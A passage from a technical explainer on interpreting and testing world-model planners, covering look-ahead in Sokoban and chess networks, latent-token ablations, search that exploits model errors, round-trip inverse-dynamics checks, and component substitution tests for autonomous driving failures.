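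The account does not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, and 21 channels have no clear meaning. Seemingly irrelevant details, such as the shape of an obstacle, sometimes change the chosen plan. Still, four more agents trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and weights, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

### Why Sokoban was an easy case

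The agent's hidden state has the same shape as the board, so researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. In a driving model, each part of the latent state may not correspond to one part of the road.

Sokoban plans also involve few concepts, and two with five values each were enough to steer the agent. A plan for passing the van involves continuous positions and speeds, other people's intentions, and areas hidden from view. An engineer who overlooks one of these would not know which edit to try.

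The simulator is exact and has no randomness, so Bush and colleagues could label every square by letting the agent finish the level. They could also replay a level with and without an edit and know that the edit caused any difference, which nobody can do with a real street.

The missing dynamics model also limits what the results show about latent rollouts. Taufeeque and colleagues found parts of a model of the game in the weights. These parts move a path to the square where a push would take the box, and they block pushes into walls. But the experiments edited the agent's intended moves rather than predicted states. In a planner like MuZero, the corresponding experiment would edit a predicted state partway down the search tree and check whether the search then picks the move that the edited state favours.

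### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban studies followed a similar investigation of chess. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network looks ahead internally. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not.

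Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, and copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then rated the correct move much lower, those values contained information it needed.

The altered board determines what the test measures. A very different board changes almost everything inside the network, so the researchers looked for small alterations that strongly affected the full network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. These alterations probably change the deeper tactics while leaving simple rules of thumb intact.

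The most revealing square was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect of patching any unrelated square averaged 0.55. The researchers also found that one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers controlling how information moves between squares links this future move to the present one. Setting it to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

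*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. In positions with two promising lines of play, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle, so a result from one kind of position may not hold in another. Probes also decoded the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. Cruz points out that patching can miss information that acts indirectly or through several parts of the network at once.

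Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later found that the network can work out the right move and then play a different one. They read off the preferred move after each layer and identified 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, and editing it still changed the probability of the correct move. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of who would win favoured the position after the correct move.

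Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves over sacrifices. When they pushed the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of push raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, clearly more than random pushes did. But the pushed network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than unblock solutions the network had already found.

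In the car example, an intervention might confirm that predicting a pedestrian makes braking more likely, even if the car still drives on because its tendency to drive smoothly has a stronger effect. Researchers therefore need to measure the car's final action as well as the change in the probability of braking.

### When replacing latent tokens changes nothing

Some models that answer questions about images generate latent tokens before the answer, much as some driving models do before outputting a path. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced these tokens with uninformative ones in four such designs. Accuracy stayed largely the same, and in some cases rose slightly, even though the models had been trained to produce the tokens and appeared to reason with them.

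The tokens might have had no effect because they were too poor to be useful, so the paper also proposes supplying ideal tokens. If the answers improve, the model can use good tokens but has trouble producing them. If the answers don't improve, the model probably doesn't use the tokens at all.

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also replaced tokens with noise, and gave the noise the same average and spread as the real tokens to keep it plausible. The answers barely changed. Noise matched in this way can still be unrealistic. For example, if one latent number is always twice another, independent noise can match the average and spread of each but break the relationship between them. This would be a serious problem if the answers had changed, because the noise might merely have disrupted the model, but it matters less when they stayed almost the same.

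### Tests on robots and driving models

Few published tests change a driving model's latent predictions and then measure its driving. The most direct is in *ForeDrive* (2026), whose planner receives predicted latent states for several future moments. The developers kept the trained model fixed and altered only these predictions, on 12,147 NAVSIM scenes. They replaced the predictions with latent states computed from the real future, states from another scene, or copies of the present state. In other tests, they shuffled the predictions' order in time, hid three quarters of them, or removed them all.

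Removing the predictions made the car drive more cautiously and make less progress, which lowered its score. Collisions did not cause most of the drop. The order of the predictions made no difference to the score, which was 89.4 whether they were in sequence or shuffled. A planner that followed the pedestrian step by step should react when her position at two seconds appears in the slot for half a second, because the timing could decide whether the car hits her. The developers conclude that the planner probably treats the predictions as general context rather than as an ordered rollout.

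Shuffling may also change little because the predictions are smoother than real latent states, which makes neighbouring moments look alike. An average score can stay the same while individual paths change. States from the real future may have added only 0.2 points because the planner had trained on smoother inputs and could not use the extra detail, so the small gain does not show that the predictions were nearly perfect.

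*PlanWAM* (2026) provides less direct evidence because it compares separately trained models. It reports scores of 93.4 for a model without a predicted future, 93.5 with a general prediction and 93.8 with one trained specifically for planning. Like DynVLA's scores, these do not show whether a finished model depends on its prediction. Most of the gain came from using the prediction to choose between candidate paths rather than to generate them, so that choice is a sensible place to intervene.

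A token swap can easily measure the wrong thing. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) replaced the latent tokens generated by a robot's control network with tokens from another attempt at the same task. This raised the error in predicted scene changes by 189.9%, and setting the tokens to zero raised it by 180.7%. The decoder therefore needs the right tokens to predict what will change, but these results do not show that the robot's arm would have moved differently.

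Edits to written reasoning are more common, and their results depend on what other inputs the model has. Chembu and colleagues gave driving models written reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model also had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. A model that generates dynamics tokens usually has both inputs, so a test of its tokens should also try withholding those inputs.

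Reasoning had a large effect in a simulated robot task where only language specified the goal. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a robot policy a corrupted instruction, which made it fail more often, and then inserted the reasoning the policy had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Repairing a failure is more convincing than causing one, because random disruption can easily cause a failure but will rarely repair one.

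Another approach is to change the scene and let the model reason again. Manalu and colleagues removed an object that the written reasoning had singled out, then checked the new reasoning and the new path. The same test would work with latent predictions. But if the prediction and the path both change, the prediction may not have caused the path to change, because each could have responded separately to the edited image.

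For dynamics tokens, a convincing experiment would copy the tokens for a pedestrian entering the lane into a scene where the lane is empty, and check whether the car plans to brake. Tokens from another empty lane should not change the planned path, and empty-lane tokens in the pedestrian's scene should make braking less likely. DynVLA moved tokens between scenes, but only in the image decoder. Bush and colleagues showed in Sokoban that editing a particular part of the internal plan produces the particular change in behaviour that the edit implies. No published study appears to have shown this in a driving model.

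## Executing plans to test the predictions behind them

A planner that searches through latent rollouts always acts on its predictions, but the plan it picks may still fail. The most direct test is to execute the plan, usually in a simulator, and compare its true cost with the predicted cost. Researchers who did this found that a longer search can make a plan worse while the model predicts it is improving.

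### How the cross-entropy method searches

Most of the robot planners in these studies use the cross-entropy method. With typical settings, its steps are:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve, which has a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence.
2. Roll out each sequence and calculate its predicted cost, usually the squared latent distance to a goal image.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
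4. Replace the mean and spread of the bell curve with those of the 30 survivors.
5. Repeat until 30 rounds are complete, then return the final mean as the plan.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) lists these settings for a small world model that plans routes between two rooms. The whole search takes 9,000 rollouts. For the car approaching the pedestrian, the first batch would contain many mixtures of braking and accelerating. The sequences kept from it would mostly brake, so the second batch would mainly be variations on braking. By the last round, the 300 sequences would be nearly identical.

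### Why searching favours errors

Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost plus an error:

$$\hat c(a) = c(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

Suppose all 300 candidates are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner then picks the candidate with the most negative error, which averages about $-2.9\sigma$. The errors of the 30 candidates it keeps average about $-1.75\sigma$. A model can therefore be right on average and still badly underestimate the cost of the plan the planner chooses. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006.

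Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true costs vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, independently of the errors, the share of a difference in predicted cost that reflects a real difference is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The share is 90% at $\tau = 3\sigma$ and 50% at $\tau = \sigma$. Early in a search the candidates vary greatly, so the planner selects mostly on quality. Later they resemble each other, $\tau$ shrinks, and the planner may select mostly on error. This doesn't always happen, because similar plans often have similar errors, and an error that all candidates share doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses.

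*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\sigma$ measures the model's error. Going from 300 candidates to 9,000 raises this bound only from $6.8\sigma$ to $8.5\sigma$, while doubling $\sigma$ doubles the bound. The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, so it doesn't cover the cross-entropy method, which draws each batch around the plans that scored best in the previous one and can move the whole search into a region where the model is wrong.

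### What happens when the search runs longer

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by executing the plan after every iteration instead of only after the last. In their Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two simulated rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner uses the world model from *DINO-WM* (2024), which predicts the features that a frozen vision network would extract from future images.

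After 11 iterations, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems. Success fell to 39% after 30 iterations, the usual setting, and to 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost, calculated from the image the simulator reached, rose after iteration 11.

A plan is *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, such as meaningless images optimised until a classifier confidently labels them as cats. A planner's *adversarial rate* is how often its final plan fails on problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved. On Wall, there were 122 such problems and the final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

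This rate probably includes some instability. The iterations together solved 82% of the problems, but no single iteration solved more than 56%, so different iterations must have solved different problems. A planner that just fluctuated around the goal would also have a positive rate. In all 61 cases that allowed a comparison, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier working one, but this is weak evidence because the search lowers predicted cost anyway.

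Executing 50 candidates from a single iteration gave a more convincing measurement. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. By the formula above, the variance of the errors was about a fifth of the variance in true cost at iteration 10 and exceeded it at iteration 20.

Errors in Wall's training data made the problem worse there, but it also appeared elsewhere. Tian, Wen and Li tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some of these used a different planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost. Seven combinations had adversarial rates of 14% to 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less. Those seven included both planners and all three world models.

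The researchers clipped every action to the range in the training data, but this did not solve the problem. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 37% on Wall and stayed at 16% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside the range before clipping, so the trouble came from unusual combinations of ordinary actions. A car's planner could similarly find an odd sequence of normal pedal movements for which the model wrongly predicts a clear road.

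### Why the model cannot flag its own bad plans

Ideally, a system would recognise an adversarial plan before acting on it. Tian, Wen and Li tested several scores for detecting such plans, using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
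|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other measures of unfamiliarity | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Even the figures in the last row are inflated, because the researchers picked the best measure for each task after seeing the results. Scores based on the planned actions reached at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

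These results are poor because the search has already optimised the predicted trajectory to end at the goal, so the prediction looks normal whether or not the plan works. In all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube, the predicted end state of an adversarial plan was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Decoding that state would not help an inspector either, since the picture would probably show the agent at its goal.

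Jia and colleagues found the same problem in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. When they applied the planner's cost function to the outcomes reached in the simulator, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. On the predicted outcomes, its AUROC was 0.54. The cost function could evidently distinguish a half-open door from an open one, but the dynamics model had predicted an open door when the plan left it half-open.

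Robotics has a more general version of this difficulty. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and conclude that judgments requiring the least time and resources tend to be the least credible. Scores that a model calculates about itself are the easiest to get, but they describe the model and give only indirect evidence about the task.

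### Reading the actions back

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan comes with actions that a checker can compare with the predicted states. If the planned actions should move an agent 10 units but the predicted states show it moving 5, something is wrong, even if both end at the goal.

Tian, Wen and Li turned this into a *round-trip check*. They trained a small inverse-dynamics network, which takes two consecutive latent states and estimates the actions between them. It learns from real recordings, where the right answer is known. During planning, it reads the actions back from the predicted states, and the check averages the squared mismatch with the planned actions:

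$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| \mathrm{inv}(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2$$

These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, so $H$ is the number of blocks and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$. The planner minimises $\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ at every iteration so that the penalty keeps the same influence on the ranking.

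**Only the sum of each block is recoverable.** In an open room, the movements (2, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) take an agent to the same place. The states before and after the block determine the total, 3, but not the five individual movements. A network that had to estimate each movement would do best by choosing 0.6 for all five. The first block would then have a squared error of 3.2, even though it has exactly the effect the model predicts. In TwoRoom, another task with a door, a network recovered the sums with an $R^2$ of 0.96 but the single actions with an $R^2$ of −0.04. A network more than twenty times larger improved the single-action $R^2$ by at most 0.02.

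The table shows all thirteen combinations. Success rates are for a single plan without replanning. JEPA-WM is the third released world model, PushT involves pushing a T-shaped block, and Reacher is a two-jointed arm.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
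| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
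| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check takes little time. In the two cases that Tian, Wen and Li timed, the network trained in 4.5 and 15 minutes and added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. All seven planners with high adversarial rates improved, and the improvement was statistically significant for five of them. None of the other six improved significantly, and five of them did slightly or clearly worse. It therefore makes sense to measure the adversarial rate first, and the researchers suggest using about 50 separate problems to do so.

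Even with the check, a long enough search apparently finds plans that pass it and still fail. On Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30. On Reacher, where the effects of joint torques aren't simply additive, the check raised success by only four points. The inverse-dynamics network can also make mistakes. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that such networks accumulate errors at the edges of their training data, where a reliable check on the world model is most needed.

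For driving, a more serious limit is that the check covers only what the plan's own actions determine, which excludes the pedestrian's movements. If the model wrongly predicts that she will stop at the edge of the van, the car's predicted motion still matches the planned pedal inputs, so the residual is zero and the car drives on.

### Other ways to check a predicted outcome

The closest earlier method is *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which also reads actions back from predicted transitions and adds the mismatch to the planning cost. The paper reports consistent improvements across four world models and six tasks. ACID reads back each action separately, which is the same as the round-trip check when a model predicts one state per action.

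The difference matters with blocks of five. Tian, Wen and Li tried ACID's target with their own network and reached 64% on Wall, compared with 76% for the sum. When the agent could replan, ACID's target reached 76%, below the unmodified planner's 88%. ACID's developers did not run this comparison, and they use a different kind of network, so the comparison is a fair test of the target but not of the complete method.

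*FICReg* uses the same idea during training. An inverse-dynamics network trained on real transitions evaluates the dynamics model's predictions, so that the dynamics model learns to preserve the effect of each action.

Another approach is to train several dynamics models and penalise plans on which their predictions disagree. Tian, Wen and Li did this on Wall with the released model and four retrained ones. They reached 61%, compared with 39% for the plain planner, but the round-trip check did better. Models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, particularly if the recordings are wrong.

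*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) introduced LEAP, which measures the distance between a plan's predicted outcome and the goal in latent space and also decodes physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the last two predicted states. A plan has to match the goal in both the latent space and the decoded quantities. Across four simulated tasks, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials, compared with 77.5% for the cross-entropy method with the same world model.

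Most of that gain came from the rest of LEAP, which includes a network that suggests a starting plan and improves the plan by following gradients instead of sampling. In a smaller set of trials, the cross-entropy method averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the second reading 91.0%, and the complete system 96.5%, so the second reading accounts for 5.5 of the 19.5 points. Both readings also come from the same predicted state, so if the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian stopped, both will show her standing still. LEAP also needs a numerical description of the goal, which a photograph alone doesn't provide.

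Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, compared the futures robots predicted with what their cameras recorded after they acted. Successful attempts generally matched their predictions better. A classifier using only this match separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for another. Those figures exclude the tasks where failed attempts matched their predictions better, so they overstate how well the method works in general.

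In some of the excluded tasks, the robot got stuck and little in the scene moved, which made the future very easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*. A good match between prediction and outcome is therefore strong evidence only when something in the scene has changed.

This comparison also comes too late to prevent a bad action, because it requires the real outcome. Before the system acts, Ruan and colleagues sample several futures and choose the one closest to the consensus. This raised success from 66.6% to 67.3% on one benchmark and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. The gains are small, and a consensus cannot expose a mistake that all the samples share.

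### Evidence that search is often reliable

The six combinations with low adversarial rates show that a long search isn't always harmful. In PointMaze, the final plan still solved all 50 problems that any iteration had solved. This agrees with an earlier result by Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They compared predicted and true costs on 50 PointMaze trajectories and found "practically no model-simulator gap" for the cross-entropy method. Some researchers choose this method partly for its robustness, as in *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026). The method is robust in PointMaze, but the results in Wall show that it isn't robust in general.

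Planners can also fail because they search too little. Jia and colleagues took failed problems with a known solution and compared that solution's predicted cost with those of the candidates the planner had tried. On PushT with DINO-WM, the known solution had the lowest predicted cost in 29 of 34 failures, so the model ranked it correctly but the search had missed it. Using four times as many candidates raised success from 62 to 70 of 96 problems.

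They reached the same verdict for 19 of 25 failures on Wall. This is compatible with the adversarial plans there, although the two findings seem to conflict. A model can rate a failing final plan above a working plan from an earlier iteration, and a direct route through the door above both. The search then moves from the working plan to the failing one without finding the route that the model would rate highest. The planners in the two studies also performed differently; the one that Jia and colleagues tested solved 61% of its Wall problems.

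On Metaworld, however, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than all the candidates. Quadrupling the search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. With JEPA-WM they rose from 27 to 34, an increase that could easily be chance.

Jia and colleagues then kept the PushT tasks and the planner fixed and degraded only the dynamics model by storing its numbers with less precision. For DINO-WM, the share of failures in which the model ranked a bad plan above a better one rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy, and not just the type of task, determines whether more search helps.

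**Replanning can help a robot recover from a bad start.** On Wall, the standard replanning procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse. By the second plan, the ordinary planner had succeeded on 88% of problems, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

Replanning also makes adversarial plans easy to overlook, because a benchmark that reports only the final success rate counts a recovery as a success. An agent that stops on the wrong side of a wall can try again, but a car can't undo hitting a pedestrian, so the success rate of the first plan matters more in driving than these benchmarks suggest.

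### Does each refinement reduce real risk?

The same test applies to planners that start with a rough plan and improve it in small steps. Many of these follow the gradient of the predicted cost, which is the direction in which changing the actions lowers that cost fastest. With $\hat c = c + \varepsilon$ as before, each step moves the plan along

$$-\nabla \hat c(a) = -\nabla c(a) - \nabla \varepsilon(a)$$

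The first term improves the plan, while the second makes the model underestimate the plan's cost more. As the plan approaches the best one nearby, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the second can become the larger of the two.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted and actual results of plans for a four-legged robot that learned to find its way through a simulated maze. The researchers took 720 moments from the robot's attempts, refined the plan at each one, and executed it after different numbers of gradient steps, always from exactly the same state. The true distance from the target, measured in the latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and true distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

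Refinement also spoiled the model's ability to compare plans. Given eight recorded action sequences, the model picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Given eight plans that the search had optimised against the model's predictions for up to 90 gradient steps each, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network to propose plans and used the world model mainly to choose between them. Without refinement, the robot reached its goal in 84.0% of attempts. Two gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal, raised this to 94.7%, while 10 and 20 steps gave 91.3% and 90.7%. LEAP showed a similar pattern, averaging 94.0% success after 5 optimiser steps, 96.5% after 10 and 91.0% after 20. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), when the initial samples came from learned skills, a planner that picked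 the best of them did as well or nearly as well on three tasks as planners that refined them. A little refinement often helps, but the predicted cost does not show when to stop, so the right amount has to be found by executing plans.

Better training can also make gradients more reliable. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned a world model on slightly altered actions and latent states, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. Gradient planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Adding simulator-corrected versions of the planner's own trajectories to the training data was less effective, so training on more of the relevant situations was not enough to match this result.

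Diffusion planners, which some driving models use, need a modified test. A draft $x_k$ partway through the process is a mixture of a finished path $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_k = \sqrt{\alpha_k}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_k$ rises towards 1 as the process continues. The network estimates the noise at every pass, and solving the equation for $x_0$ with that estimate gives the network's current prediction of the finished path. Researchers should execute this prediction instead of the draft itself, because a car that followed an early draft would zigzag, which would show only that the draft was noisy.

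A diffusion model that only imitates human drivers has less opportunity to exploit a world model's errors, because its denoising passes move a path towards typical human ones instead of optimising a predicted score. The opportunity grows when designers steer the passes with a learned risk score, or generate many paths and keep the one with the best score.

Suppose a driving model drafts a path past the van and revises it three times, and its predicted risk of hitting the pedestrian falls from 30% to 10%, 3% and then 1%. Engineers run each of the four versions many times in a simulator, starting from the same moment but varying the pedestrian's walking speed. The car hits the pedestrian in 28%, 9%, 8% and 15% of runs, respectively. (These figures are invented.) The first revision reduced the collision rate, the second hardly changed it, and the third increased it even though the predicted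 risk fell.

The engineers would also have to repeat the refinement from different random starts, because a single sequence of drafts could easily mislead them. When Liu and colleagues changed only the random starting actions in the maze, 48% of tasks switched between success and failure. The simulated pedestrian must react realistically, since a real pedestrian may stop or hurry when the car slows down.

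Even if the risk really drops, the refinement may not be responding to the pedestrian. Each pass might simply slow the car down, which makes most paths safer whether or not the network has detected anyone. Removing the pedestrian from the scene would help show which is happening. If the later drafts slow down just as much on an empty road, the refinement is slowing the car regardless of the pedestrian.

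## Tracing an unsafe decision to one component

Executing a plan can show that it fails, but engineers still have to find out which part of the system to repair. Retraining the dynamics model won't help if the encoder failed to detect a pedestrian, and a longer search may do harm if the dynamics model mispredicts the pedestrian's movements. The most direct approach is a *substitution test*, in which engineers replace one part with a correct version and count how many failures disappear. Engineers have used these tests to clearly identify the faulty part in some simple simulated tasks, but the tests are harder to run and interpret on driving models whose parts were trained together.

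### Four faults behind the same failure to brake

In the braking example, a working planner gives hard braking a predicted cost of 8 and holding speed a cost of 100, because holding speed hits the pedestrian. A fault in any of the four parts can make the car drive on:

- **Perception:** The encoder misses the pedestrian, so every rollout starts with an empty lane. Holding speed costs 0 and braking costs 8.
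- **Dynamics:** The latent state contains the pedestrian, but the dynamics model predicts that she will stop at the edge of the van. Holding speed again costs 0 and braking 8.
- **Reward:** The rollout correctly shows a collision, but the engineers set the penalty for it at 5 instead of 100. Holding speed costs 5 and braking 8.
- **Planner:** The predictions and costs are right, but the search tries only holding speed and very light braking. Every candidate hits the pedestrian, and the planner picks holding speed at a cost of 100.

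A log of the predicted costs would reveal the planner fault, since a working planner should not choose an action with a cost of 100 when braking has a cost of 8. The perception and dynamics faults produce identical costs in the log, so engineers have to inspect the latent states or change one of the components to tell them apart.

### Why the least accurate part may not be at fault

Measuring each component's error separately and blaming the one with the largest error can mislead. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which named the problem *objective mismatch*. Engineers train a dynamics model to predict the next state but use it to earn reward, and its predictions can improve without increasing the reward.

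Researchers trained 1,000 dynamics models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared its likelihood, the probability it gave to what actually happened next, with the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with models that had higher likelihood on recordings of an expert, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole range of possible states.

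They then tampered with a cart model that earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to find values that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. In the example they plotted, the original and altered models led to similar planned actions except at one moment.

A car's dynamics model could likewise predict ordinary traffic very well and be wrong only about people who step out from behind vans. Its average error would be tiny because such moments are rare, yet those mistakes could cause most of the serious accidents.

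Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to situations near an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the many remedies since. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the model and the policy together on a single objective. This may improve performance, but it makes the parts depend on each other's errors, so the faulty one is harder to find.

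### How to replace one part at a time

A substitution test measures a part by its effect on the outcome. Let $F$ be the share of test scenes in which the system fails, and $F_i$ the share after engineers replace part $i$ with a correct version and leave everything else alone. The replacement recovers

$$R_i = F - F_i$$

What counts as a correct version differs for each part:

| Part | Replacement | What stays the same |
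|---|---|---|
| Encoder | A latent state known to contain the pedestrian's true position | Dynamics model, cost, search |
| Dynamics model | A simulator that carries out each candidate plan, after which the encoder processes the resulting images | Encoder, cost, search |
| Cost function | The true cost of each predicted outcome, such as 100 for any collision | Encoder, dynamics model, search |
| Planner | A plan known to work, added to the candidates | Encoder, dynamics model, cost |

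Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran the dynamics test on two of the tasks from the previous section. They replaced the learned dynamics model with the true environment and kept the encoder, the cost and the number of candidates. On Cube, success rose from 66.2% to 76.8%, so true dynamics removed about a third of the failures. On TwoRoom, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, a difference that could be chance over 600 episodes.

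Gao and colleagues then looked at what the search had tried in the remaining failures. In 86 of 87 on TwoRoom and 127 of 139 on Cube, none of the recorded candidates would have reached the goal, so better predictions could not have helped. When the search did find candidates that would have reached the goal, the cost almost always ranked one of them first. They left out PushT because a problem with the simulator's physics would have confounded the result.

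For the planner, Jia and colleagues turned the last row of the table into an exact rule. Let $\bar a$ be a plan known to work and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of candidates the search tried. A failure is a *search failure* if

$$\hat c(\bar a) < \min_{a \in \mathcal{C}} \hat c(a)$$

which means the planner would have chosen the working plan if it had tried it. Otherwise it is a *scoring failure*, because the predicted cost of a failing candidate was at least as low. A scoring failure can come from the dynamics model or from the cost function. On the Metaworld robot-arm tasks it came from the dynamics model, since the same cost function worked well on real outcomes.

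A longer search may not fix a failure labeled as a search failure, and when a failure is labeled as a scoring failure, the search may also have missed a good plan. The label can also change with the task. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on PushT, half of one model's failures became scoring failures.

A replacement that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that helps. If a car's planner ignores pedestrians, replacing its encoder with perfect perception will not prevent the car from hitting them, even if the encoder missed every pedestrian. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) therefore records such results as unresolved in its substitution tests of a system that manages investments. It also tests components in combination, because some repairs work only together.

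### When two repairs overlap

Suppose engineers test a driving system on 1,000 simulated scenes with pedestrians and correct perception, dynamics or both. (The figures are invented.)

| Corrected parts | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Perception | 12% |
| Dynamics | 14% |
| Both | 2% |

Correcting perception removes 8 percentage points if the engineers do it first, from 20% to 12%, and 12 points if they do it after correcting dynamics, from 14% to 2%. Correcting dynamics removes 6 points if they do it first and 10 if they do it second. Correcting both removes more than the sum of correcting each alone because in some scenes both are wrong, and repairing one leaves the other to cause the accident.

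The *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders:

$$\phi_{\text{perception}} = \frac{8 + 12}{2} = 10, \qquad \phi_{\text{dynamics}} = \frac{6 + 10}{2} = 8$$

The shares add up to 18 points, which is what the two repairs achieve together. The remaining 2 points come from the cost function, the planner or unavoidable accidents.

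The number of test runs doubles with each added part. Two parts need four runs, all four parts of a planner need 16, and ten parts would need 1,024. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for 18 language models on 880 programming problems. That was possible only because every model had already attempted every problem and a group of models counted as successful if any member solved the problem. Parts of a driving system interact less predictably, so each combination needs its own simulations.

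**An average share is not the cause of any particular accident.** The same four failure rates can arise from very different sets of accidents. Assume that no repair ever causes a new accident, and sort the 200 failures by what would have prevented them:

| What would have prevented the accident | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
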